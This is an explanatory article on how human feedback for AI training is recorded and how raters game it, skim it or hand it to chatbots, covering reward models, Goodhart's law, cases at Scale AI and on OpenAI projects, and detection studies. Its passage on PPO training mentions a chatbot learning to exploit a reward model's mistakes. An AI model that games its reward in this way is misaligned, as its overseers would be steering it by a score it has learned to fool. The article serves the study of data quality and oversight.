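# Gaming and superficial completion of human feedback and oversight records in AI training

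## How human judgements become training data, and how a record can mislead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models, especially chatbots, on people's judgements of the models' answers. A person may compare two answers, score or correct one, or write a better one. A computer system records this feedback, and a training program adjusts the model to produce more of what people marked as good. Human judgement also steers AI systems already in use, for example when someone approves or refuses an action that a coding assistant proposes.

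Here, a *rater* is a person who compares, scores, corrects or writes model answers for training or evaluation. An *overseer* reviews other people's ratings or approves an AI system's actions. The *record* is what the system keeps of a judgement: the choice, the written justification, the time spent, the approval. Training software receives only the record, so if a rater fills in every field without reading the answers, the software processes the entry exactly as it would a careful one.

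### From a comparison to a chatbot

The basic task is the *preference comparison*, in which a rater sees two model answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this works so well partly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters usually mark their choice on a scale. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, used a scale with eight steps in its early work, and the even number left no room for a tie. But before training, the developer reduces the rating to a binary label, so a hesitant choice and an emphatic one end up the same. The label is also only relative, because the rater has to pick one answer even if both are wrong.

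Many developers buy comparisons from data vendors. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, the vendor delivers weekly batches, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Some projects also ask raters to explain their choices, which gives an overseer something to check. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in five countries, with written explanations for 44% of the ratings.

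*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI used human judgements to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons, and one careless ranking of nine answers would have added 36 doubtful comparisons to the data.

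The comparisons train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward r. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

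For each recorded comparison, the training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. If the record has A as the winner, the penalty in the example is about 0.31. If it has B, the penalty is about 1.31, and the program shifts the reward model's parameters to raise B's reward relative to A's. Nothing in this arithmetic depends on how the rater arrived at the choice. (How much damage wrong labels do in practice is a matter for experiment, and a later section takes it up.)

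Developers test a reward model by its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.4% for raters whose comparisons were used in training and 69.6% for other raters. Raters shown the same answers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would have. But pairwise accuracy only measures how well the model predicts recorded choices, so a reward model trained and tested on the choices of people who never read the answers could still score very well.

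In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step. An extra term in the objective keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because a chatbot trained too hard on the score learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the recorded pairs.

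### Other records that steer a model

Written answers affect the model more directly than comparisons do, because the model learns to reproduce the answers. If a contractor pastes in text from another chatbot, the model learns to imitate that chatbot.

With a grading rubric, a person writes criteria, and other people or AI models apply them to many answers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes classifiers based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that checked model outputs against human-written rules, with the results used as rewards. A badly drafted rule affects every answer the classifier checks. Even well-qualified people find it hard to draft criteria. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a test of reward models, had a small group of PhD students write criteria for comparisons and discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific.

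Users also leave records. Many chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer, and some occasionally show two answers side by side and ask which is better. Lambert notes that a company may train on these clicks or only use them to compare its models. With AI agents, which run commands and edit files, the record is often an approval. The agent proposes an action, the person clicks to allow it, and the log records the click and its time. The approval takes effect immediately, whether or not anyone later trains on it.

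### What a company can observe

A company that pays for ratings rarely watches the raters work. It has indirect evidence of that work, mainly the time spent, the *agreement rate* (how often two raters, or a rater and a reference label, give the same answer), results on *golden questions* (tasks with known answers, mixed into ordinary work), and reviewers' scores.

*PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of AI judges of long videos, gives a good example of such traces. Its team recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each pair of answers to three of them. One item in ten was a trivial attention check, and the team discarded all ratings from any worker who failed. Workers' median times ranged from 7 to 11 minutes. Agreement among the three was 0.781, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, and workers chose the answer the team had intended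 to win in 93.0% of ratings.

That last figure is the most valuable, but ordinary preference data cannot supply it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preferences are subjective and often have no true label. Companies therefore include a few items that do have one. In an example from *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting datasets, researchers put five check questions into every batch of 40: one attention check, two repeated questions and two tweets whose labels the team had already settled. They dropped every batch with two or more wrong answers, which removed 12% of the data.

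Newer projects also guard against participants using chatbots. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people judge posts about well-being, researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected or copied text. They concede that no protocol rules out AI use completely. A reviewer's score has a different weakness, because it is itself a record of a judgement and the reviewer may have skimmed the work.

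### One record, three raters

In an invented but ordinary record, a user asks how to take the pedals off a bicycle. Answer A is short, and answer B is more than twice as long.

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Choice | B, slightly better |
| Justification | "B is more accurate and its steps are easier to follow." |
| Time on task | 4 min 12 s |
| Latest golden question | Passed |
| Reviewer's score | 4 out of 5 |

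A rater could have produced this record by reading both answers and noticing that A tells the user to turn both pedals anticlockwise. That would tighten the left pedal, which has a reversed thread. B gets the thread right.

Another rater chose answer B within ten seconds because it was longer, typed a sentence that would fit almost any pair, and looked at a phone until the time on the timer seemed reasonable. A third pasted both answers into a chatbot, asked for a verdict with a one-line reason, and copied the result back.

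All three raters picked the right answer, and this one entry can't be used to tell them apart. But if the long answer had contained the mistake about the thread, the careful rater would have switched to the short one, the second rater would still have chosen the long one, and the third would have followed the chatbot's choice, right or wrong. A reward model trained on many records from the second rater would learn to reward length, and Lambert lists wordiness among the known biases of preference data.

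A high agreement rate doesn't prove that raters were careful. Two raters who always pick the longer answer will agree every time, and two who consult the same chatbot will agree nearly every time. OpenAI's screened contractors, who had detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed more often, at 77.3%, though that doesn't mean they were careless.

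### Five things that can go wrong, or only seem to

*Superficial completion* means filling in a record without doing the reading, checking or judging that it reports. The second rater's ten-second choice is a clear example. Waiting for the timer is *metric gaming*, which means trying to improve the recorded measure of one's work instead of the work itself. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A tired rater may click through a batch without thinking about any measure, and a diligent rater may learn to spot golden questions and take extra care only on those.

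When a rater hands the work to a chatbot, the record may contain a real assessment, but not a human one, so these cases deserve their own category. The chatbot's verdict may even be better than the rater's would have been, but the buyer paid for human judgement and received another model's preferences labelled as human. The category has a grey area, because a rater can use a chatbot without handing over the judgement, for example by reading both answers and asking it to check one fact.

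A saboteur deliberately enters false judgements to damage or steer the model, whereas raters who are lazy or game the system want to be paid and are indifferent to the model. Saboteurs also have a strong reason to do well on the checks.

The last items on the list are honest disagreement and honest error, which can look just like the others in the data. Raters can apply different standards under the same word. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They also describe the *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who has no opinion but gives one because the form requires it. Such a rater may have read every word. Telling these cases apart from carelessness matters for anyone cleaning data, because filtering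 out inconsistent raters or disputed samples removes real differences of opinion along with careless answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The *Omni-Reward* team dropped another 15% of its samples because raters could not agree.

### Satisficing, moral hazard and two laws about measures

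Survey researchers encountered this problem long before AI developers did. To answer a question well, a person has to interpret it, search their memory, combine what they remember into a judgement and choose the option that fits. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), Jon Krosnick proposed that when this takes substantial effort, some people satisfice, meaning they settle for a merely satisfactory answer. In weak satisficing, they do the searching or combining incompletely or with a bias, and in strong satisficing they skip both steps. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the person's ability or motivation falls. A rater who reads answer A closely and skims answer B is satisficing weakly, and may not feel dishonest.

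In economics, moral hazard arises, according to Harris and Raviv (1979), because the agent (here the rater) would rather work less, other things equal, while the principal (the buyer) cares only about the result. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced the problem to the principal being unable to see the agent's action and therefore unable to write it into the contract. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a machine's owner sees how long it runs, which depends partly on the repairer's effort and partly on luck. With Holmstrom's numbers, the best contract based on running time alone gets half the effort that the owner could get by watching the repairer.

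Holmstrom also proved that, within the model, any further information about the agent's effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. This is a good argument for timers and golden questions. But the repairer in the model chooses only how hard to work and cannot fake the evidence, whereas a rater can inflate the recorded time by leaving a page open. Holmstrom's Nobel lecture (2018) discusses misdirected incentives and cites the bank Wells Fargo, whose bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. The buyer of ratings is in one respect worse off than the machine's owner, who can at least see whether the machine is running.

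Goodhart's law is best known in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money, and each tended to choose the version of that statistic that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the statistics chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart, whose paper on the episode survives as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a reposted account of the law's origin, he calls the original a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation, so the law is a warning rather than a theorem.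 In human feedback, time on task may track care quite well until raters learn that short times lose them work. After that, much depends on whether faking the measure is easier than doing the job.

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, holds that the more heavily people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. It goes beyond Goodhart's law by adding that the more they rely on the number, the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. In Texarkana, in the southern United States, schools paid contractors according to individual pupils' gains on a test, and only an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on that test. The scores stopped measuring learning, and the teaching got worse.

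## Paid raters at Scale AI and on OpenAI projects, 2023 to 2026

Scale AI sells labelled data to AI developers and finds many of its workers through its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Its contractors worked on a project code-named Bulba, which helped train Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Scale was supposed to supply specialists in the relevant fields for one part of the project, "Bulba Experts".

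In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. described how that programme had gone between March 2023 and April 2024, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former workers. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises the investigation at length. (The title refers to Meta, which bought 49% of Scale that month. Google then stopped working with the company.)

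### What Scale AI counted as spam

Scale's staff used the word "spam" for gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", which presumably means reasoning that contractors copied from a chatbot instead of writing themselves. Gibberish is the crudest form of superficial completion, and a contractor who copies reasoning from ChatGPT hasn't exercised their own judgement. But incorrect information can also come from someone who tried hard and didn't know the subject.

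Bulba probably had many such people. The work often called for an advanced degree, and a former contributor told Inc. that many workers didn't have one. A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributions, said that nobody ran background checks or verified degrees, even where the client required them. Arnold (2025), in *AI Management*, quotes a passage from the article in which a former contributor also recalls that there was "no authentication at the beginning".

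There were too few people to check the work. The queue manager recalled that the staff who assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into one team, where they spammed every task. Managers advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a program that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. Several memos and guidelines called for refusing or removing all contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such rules exclude careful people along with careless ones and don't test whether anyone knows the subject.

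The former contractors said that Scale often paid the spammers anyway because catching them all had become almost impossible, and that some who were caught came back. "People made so much money," one said. If a company pays before anyone has read the work, a contributor who writes nonsense in two minutes earns more per hour than one who spends twenty minutes on a good answer.

Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Scale, replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. This is compatible with much of what the former workers said, since a memo about catching spam is evidence of both the spam and an effort to catch it. If Scale paid for spam and then deleted it, Scale lost money but Google's data was no worse. Any spam that Scale missed could have become part of Bard's training. An audit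 of the batches Google received would show whether this spam got through, but Landymore cites none.

### Mistakes in the list of cheats

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI from Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters reviewed 85 documents with thousands of pages. They found lists of workers Scale suspected of cheating and a list of workers it had banned by mistake.

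The list of mistaken bans shows that Scale's checks flagged innocent people, but not how often, because it includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. A worker who gave up after a ban may never have been listed. The lists of suspects are similarly limited, since a suspicion may be unfounded.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, the union for workers at Google's parent company, and the non-profit TechEquity, describes one former Outlier worker's experience of such a ban. The worker logged in to find the account suspended for violating community guidelines, wrote to support, and received what looked like an automated reply. Three months later, a manager who knew the worker got the account restored. The worker concluded that an automated flag had been the only reason for the suspension.

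Some raters also work under accounts that belong to someone else. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake rating accounts for sale. Whoever buys a real one takes over the seller's test results and quality scores, so the company may learn nothing about the current worker from an account's good history.

### Removals from OpenAI projects

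Contractors on OpenAI's recent projects have often gone through much stricter selection. Mercor, one of the firms that hire them, claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Applicants do a video interview with an AI avatar that assesses their technical answers and how they speak.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes one of these projects, in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT. For each task, the contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise a set of possible answers. The summary gives an overseer some evidence that the contractor read the prompt, though a chatbot could write one just as easily.

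A week later, on 22 September 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which put the workforce on such projects at more than ten thousand. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that it was the fastest way to be removed. Another admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

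The projects employ reviewers, contractors who check other contractors' work and look for AI use among other faults. One of the documents sets out their rules:

- They may not use AI themselves, and this covers the writing aid Grammarly and machine translation as well as chatbots.
- They may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because detectors "are not reliable".
- They may not tell a rater why they suspect AI, since raters who know the signs can hide them more easily.
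- They should judge the overall pattern and never rely on a single clue.

The signs include repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as frequent em dashes) and very fast work. Each has innocent explanations, such as a liking for dashes or a rater's experience, which is a good reason for the rule about patterns.

The ban on detectors is the opposite of the advice Scale's managers gave their supervisors. Even a fairly accurate detector can do harm. Suppose contractors submit 1,000 texts, 100 of them written by chatbots. A detector that catches 90% of the chatbot texts and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones will flag 90 chatbot texts and 45 human ones. A third of the accusations would be false, and that share rises as cheating gets rarer. With only 20 chatbot texts among the 1,000, the same detector would flag 18 of them and 49 human ones.

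Human reviewers make mistakes too, and nobody has published how many. Reviewers and raters often post examples in Slack advice channels and ask whether they are AI-generated. "Usually the answer is yes," one contractor told Cox. But people post examples that already look suspicious, and there is no known answer to check their colleagues' opinions against.

When companies keep the signs of cheating secret, accused raters can't rebut the accusation because they don't know the reason for it. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that platforms withhold the reasons for suspensions to stop scammers, but objected that this punishes honest people for what dishonest ones do. Both points are reasonable. A company could reduce the conflict while keeping the signs secret by having a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first one's verdict, recheck the work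 before anyone loses a job.

Mercor, which had employed two of Cox's sources, replied that it hires experts for their judgement, that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes anyone as soon as it confirms a violation.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one to damage the model. Unlike random choice, which is superficial completion, picking the worst answer is sabotage and requires the rater to read the answers.

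A rater who picks between two answers at random would agree with raters like OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors 50% of the time. Those contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a rater who always reverses an honest choice would agree with them only 27.4% of the time. Reversed choices are therefore easier to detect than random ones if other people rate the same pairs. If nobody else does, reversed choices do more harm, because random errors partly cancel out while reversed ones all push the reward model in the wrong direction. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, given how many other people were rating.

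### What raters told New Scientist

Matthew Sparkes interviewed workers for the New Scientist article *People training new AI models admit they just get chatbots to do it* (June 2026), three months before the 404 Media reports. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), a blog essay on AI models trained on AI text, quotes a passage from the article that describes using chatbots to do the work as seemingly widespread. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Incest" in artificial intelligence) gives a fuller account of the interviews, in which the workers appear under false names.

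"Alice" said every company she had worked for had clear rules against using AI and was visibly trying to catch people. She doubted the companies could stop it and felt no guilt.

According to the excerpts that Infrapink posted on a forum, "Bob" worked for Outlier, Scale's platform. He broke the rules by using AI for his tasks, and was then promoted to a job catching others who did the same. He looked for open chatbots in screenshots that the company took of workers' desktops at random moments. He said management wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban. His promotion suggests that Outlier's quality measures had not flagged him as a bad worker.

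"Carol" began by asking a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. That use falls in the grey area where a rater uses AI but still makes the judgement. She said it then became easier to put everything through a chatbot, and she didn't describe a moment when she decided to cheat. Many of her current projects involve inventing scenarios, so she has one model help with the scenario and another with the accompanying files.

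A model may learn directly from the text that Carol submits. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that models degrade badly if developers train them on AI output, but he called this the worst case and thought it probably doesn't happen in practice. He said that even 10% human data is enough to prevent the collapse. But even if the model doesn't collapse, a buyer who wanted human scenarios still hasn't received them.

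Together, the leaked files and anonymous accounts establish that raters at several companies have submitted work they didn't do, but they don't show how common this is. Cox's source said that "tons" had been caught "in a group of thousands", but even an exact count of the raters removed would leave out those who weren't caught and include any who were wrongly accused. People who agree to talk to a reporter about cheating are also not a random sample of raters. To estimate a rate, researchers have to study a known group of workers and find a way to detect their chatbot use, as the next section describes.

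### How time limits and pay affect a rater

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* has the most detail on raters' working conditions. Its researchers surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They found participants through social media and workers' networks, so workers with grievances may be overrepresented, and the percentages describe the respondents rather than all raters.

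Pay was low, with a median of $15 an hour. That was little more than the $14 that some of Bard's reviewers earned in 2023, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. About two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for that time.

Tasks usually have a time limit. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them thought it was often too short for accurate work. A third frequently skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. Doing so leaves no false record, but the rater then has to find another task.

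Raters can lose pay by going over the time limit. A rater at the vendor Telus described checking YouTube videos for rule violations. A video might last three hours and the limit might be five minutes, and a rater who took ten minutes would be paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate that Telus workers reported, taking ten minutes would cut the rater's effective pay to $7 an hour. The company's log may show a completed check whether the rater takes five minutes or ten.

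Some projects on Outlier apply a harsher rule: a task expires at the time limit and the worker gets nothing. If careful work meets a one-hour limit four times out of five and hasty work always meets it, a careful rater loses a fifth of the pay over many tasks. For one kind of task, workers had two hours to provoke a model into a failure and earned nothing if they did not succeed. Success there depends on both effort and luck, as it did for Holmstrom's machine repairer, and a worker who has found nothing after an hour and fifty minutes has a strong reason to report a doubtful failure as a real one.

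Other accounts agree with this. A worker writing in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, had up to three hours for some tasks but also had to find an image for each, so some colleagues looked for images beforehand, unpaid. Sometimes a platform fault used up the time and workers lost hours of work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes some British job advertisements in which Outlier warns that lower rates may apply to onboarding and to "project overtime phases". A communications expert told Bianet in 2026 that the client had sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for overruns, while the project's workforce tripled and workers had to compete for tasks.

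Raters under this pressure may have less reason to work carefully when they can't see how care is rewarded. Only 14% of the survey's respondents thought their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A manager reluctantly told The Spinoff's writer that her quality was high but her speed counted against her, and that she wasn't supposed to use all the time available. She never found out what speed to aim for. A former Outlier worker who wanted to appeal a bad score was told to do more tasks and raise the average. Because raters can track their time but can't see how a reviewer will judge their next answer, it makes sense for them to put their effort into finishing quickly.

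A manager of Google rating projects told workers at one contractor to "get your times down" or lose their jobs, whereas reviewers on OpenAI's projects treat very fast work as a sign that the rater used AI. Many raters work for more than one company, so they may be pushed to work quickly on one project and suspected of cheating if they do so on another.

Instructions can also lower the quality of a record, even without time pressure. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised content outside their expertise, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Unless the rater adds a note, a score based on part of an answer looks the same as an expert's score for the whole answer. Among the survey's respondents, 46% were given tasks without adequate training at least several times a week.

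Raters also face the threat of sudden removal. In the survey, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Losing access can cut off most of a worker's income. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* reports on an October 2026 study of 35 European Outlier workers, many of whom relied on the platform for 70% to 100% of their income. They earned €1,214 a month on average, though a few made more than €4,000 and others barely €100.

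Fear of removal makes some people careful, but it can also have the opposite effect. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* quotes a 2023 article by Josh Dzieza about a Kenyan annotator who decided to stop following the rules after an unexplained suspension. Afterward he ran several accounts, used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes, and got high marks for quality. When Dzieza spoke to him, he was using ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria.

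### Bad conditions or misconduct

Many workers and their advocates blame the working conditions. Alice said that companies that want quality data should offer quality contracts instead of hiring struggling people at starvation wages for as short a time as possible. The contractor who showed Cox the termination letter had "needed a little boost" and found no joy in the work. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, an essay on sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, accuses Scale of deliberately giving workers tasks that didn't match their skills to justify low pay.

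The companies treat the matter as misconduct. Mercor says its experts sign a contract, know the rule and lose the work if they break it. Scale AI also disputes the description of the conditions. Its *Scale and Remotasks* cites an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers, nearly 75% of whom rated their satisfaction at 4 or 5 out of 5. Workers in the union's survey also valued the flexible hours. But a person can like flexible hours and still have too little time to read an essay properly, and Scale's survey was unlikely to include people the company had already removed.

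Low pay can't be the whole explanation. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that a reviewer on Project Lily earned more than $50 an hour and described the work as "very rote", with guidelines that kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Cox doesn't say whether any of the removals happened on Lily, so the case is only suggestive. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, also reports high pay and opaque dismissals. Boredom and confusing instructions may matter as much as wages, which fits Krosnick's account of satisficing.

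Hardship alone doesn't explain the Bulba case, which in that respect fits the companies' view better. Some contributors there made good money from gibberish because hardly anyone was checking. But Scale had chosen whom to admit and how many people would check the work. Arnold partly blames Google for relying on Scale and then keeping its distance from the work. Google had told Fortune (2023) that raters were only one of several ways it improved its AI.

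The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a rater can break a contract under pressure that the company created, but they disagree about what would help. If a small group of persistent cheats causes most of the damage, removing them should work, as long as they can't return on someone else's account. If time limits and opaque scores push ordinary people into shortcuts, many of the replacements will take shortcuts under the same pressure. Vendors could test which explanation is right by giving similar raters different time limits, or contracts that reward care, which a later section discusses.

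## How many online workers hand the task to a chatbot

Researchers have estimated how often online workers hand tasks to chatbots by giving them ordinary tasks and looking for signs of AI in the text or in how the workers entered it. Most of these studies used Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific, a platform mainly for academic research. The estimates range from under 1% to more than 80%, partly because the researchers counted different things. None of the studies tested people who compare chatbot answers for an AI company, so the figures apply to those raters only indirectly.

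### Summaries of medical abstracts

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of chatbot use among online workers in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. They paid 44 MTurk workers $1 per summary to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, which they expected to take four minutes. A chatbot does this very well, and a worker only has to paste in the instructions and the abstract.

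The researchers first tested the detector GPTZero on ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT, and it caught six. They then trained their own classifier on summaries of the same abstracts, 128 written by people before ChatGPT was released and 320 generated by ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99% of the examples they had held back. Of the 46 new summaries, it gave 21 (46%) at least a 50% chance of being synthetic, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% chance.

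The published range of 33% to 46% therefore comes from two settings of one classifier. Having only 46 summaries creates more uncertainty than the choice of setting. The 95% confidence interval is 20% to 45% for the lower figure and 31% to 61% for the higher one.

Keystroke logs gave a separate check on the classifier. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the summaries, and the classifier marked the five with no pasted text as human. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, because many workers had pasted phrases from the abstract. But 13 summaries shared very little wording with the abstract, and the classifier marked 10 of those as synthetic.

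### Requests and hurdles

In July 2023 Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, took the same task to Prolific, where two of the six authors worked. They gave 168 workers no instructions about AI and estimated that about a third used it. Then they split 720 workers into nine groups to test whether requests and technical hurdles would help. The classifier gave these estimates of AI use:

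| Request | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use ChatGPT or other AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

An explicit ban combined with either hurdle cut estimated chatbot use by more than 40%, but about one worker in six still seemed to use a chatbot. Politely asking workers to use their own words had no clear effect. Each group had only about 80 people, so small differences between groups mean little.

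The researchers also asked the workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT. Among workers who were given no request and faced no hurdle, 15.8% said yes. Among those who were explicitly banned from using it and faced no hurdle, only 3.0% did, although the classifier's estimate of use was nearly the same. The ban may have changed what workers were willing to admit more than what they did. Strong evidence of ChatGPT use came from 31 workers, who either finished impossibly fast or pasted in parts of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it.

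Measures that make chatbots harder to use have a similar drawback. A researcher who disables copy and paste can no longer treat pasting as evidence of chatbot use, and the workers who still use a chatbot have found another way to do it.

The summaries that the classifier marked as synthetic scored higher on the study's measure of quality, keeping 40.1% of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information, compared with 31.2% for those it marked as human. They were also much more alike. They might have satisfied a buyer who only wanted good summaries, but they were useless for the experiment the task came from, which studied how people lose information when they retell something.

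### Keystrokes on Prolific

Two years later, in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues checked whether 928 Prolific participants had typed their own answers in three studies run between May and July 2025. A script on the survey page recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer. Typing a 60-word answer takes about 350 keystrokes, so if the script recorded only 20, most of the text came from somewhere else. The researchers then compared each flagged participant's keystrokes with the final answer by hand.

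About 9% of participants, or roughly 84 people, submitted such answers, even though the studies included measures to deter cheating. Keystrokes can't show where a text came from, so the researchers describe the answers as consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding". Their method would also miss anyone who read a chatbot's answer in another window and typed it out.

The flagged participants scored higher than the others, by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a gap of that size puts the average flagged participant ahead of about 93% of the rest. This makes it hard to find cheats by apparent quality. With the same gap, a minimum score that removed the worst tenth of honest workers would remove only about 0.3% of the cheats.

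Cheating would also distort promotions. If the company promoted everyone who scored as high as the top tenth of honest workers, about 59% of the cheats would qualify. Cheats would make up 9% of the workforce but more than a third of those promoted. The gap of 1.5 used here is the largest the researchers found, and a smaller one would weaken the effect. Still, the calculation makes Outlier's promotion of "Bob" less surprising.

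The flagged participants were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, which may mean that some were using proxies to hide where they were. Their questionnaire answers were also less consistent. Psychological questionnaires usually ask about one trait in several ways, and a careful person's answers tend to agree, so some of these participants may have submitted excellent text and then clicked carelessly through the scales. In simulations, Asher and colleagues found that this much undetected cheating could shrink a study's measured effects by 10% and raise the number of participants it needs by up to 30%.

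### The same survey on two platforms

For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. Both versions paid $1.25 and admitted only people in the United States with an approval rate above 98%. Xu and Malkin counted someone as a probable chatbot user if the person copied a long passage from the survey and pasted in a long passage from elsewhere, if the person pasted something for every open question, or if the person admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (83.7%) on MTurk.

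Flagged participants answered some questions differently from the others. When asked "What's the shape of a red ball?", most unflagged participants wrote "round" or "circle", while 80% of the flagged ones described a sphere. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people flagged in the main groups named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the 153 others.

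Even so, reading the answers did not reliably identify chatbot users. Two researchers who rated every response without using the logs judged 11 of the flagged participants to be genuine and suspected six whom the logs had not flagged. Nobody knows which of those 17 participants used a chatbot, because the study had no independent record. Xu and Malkin expect people to get worse at spotting chatbot answers as users learn to ask for less polished text.

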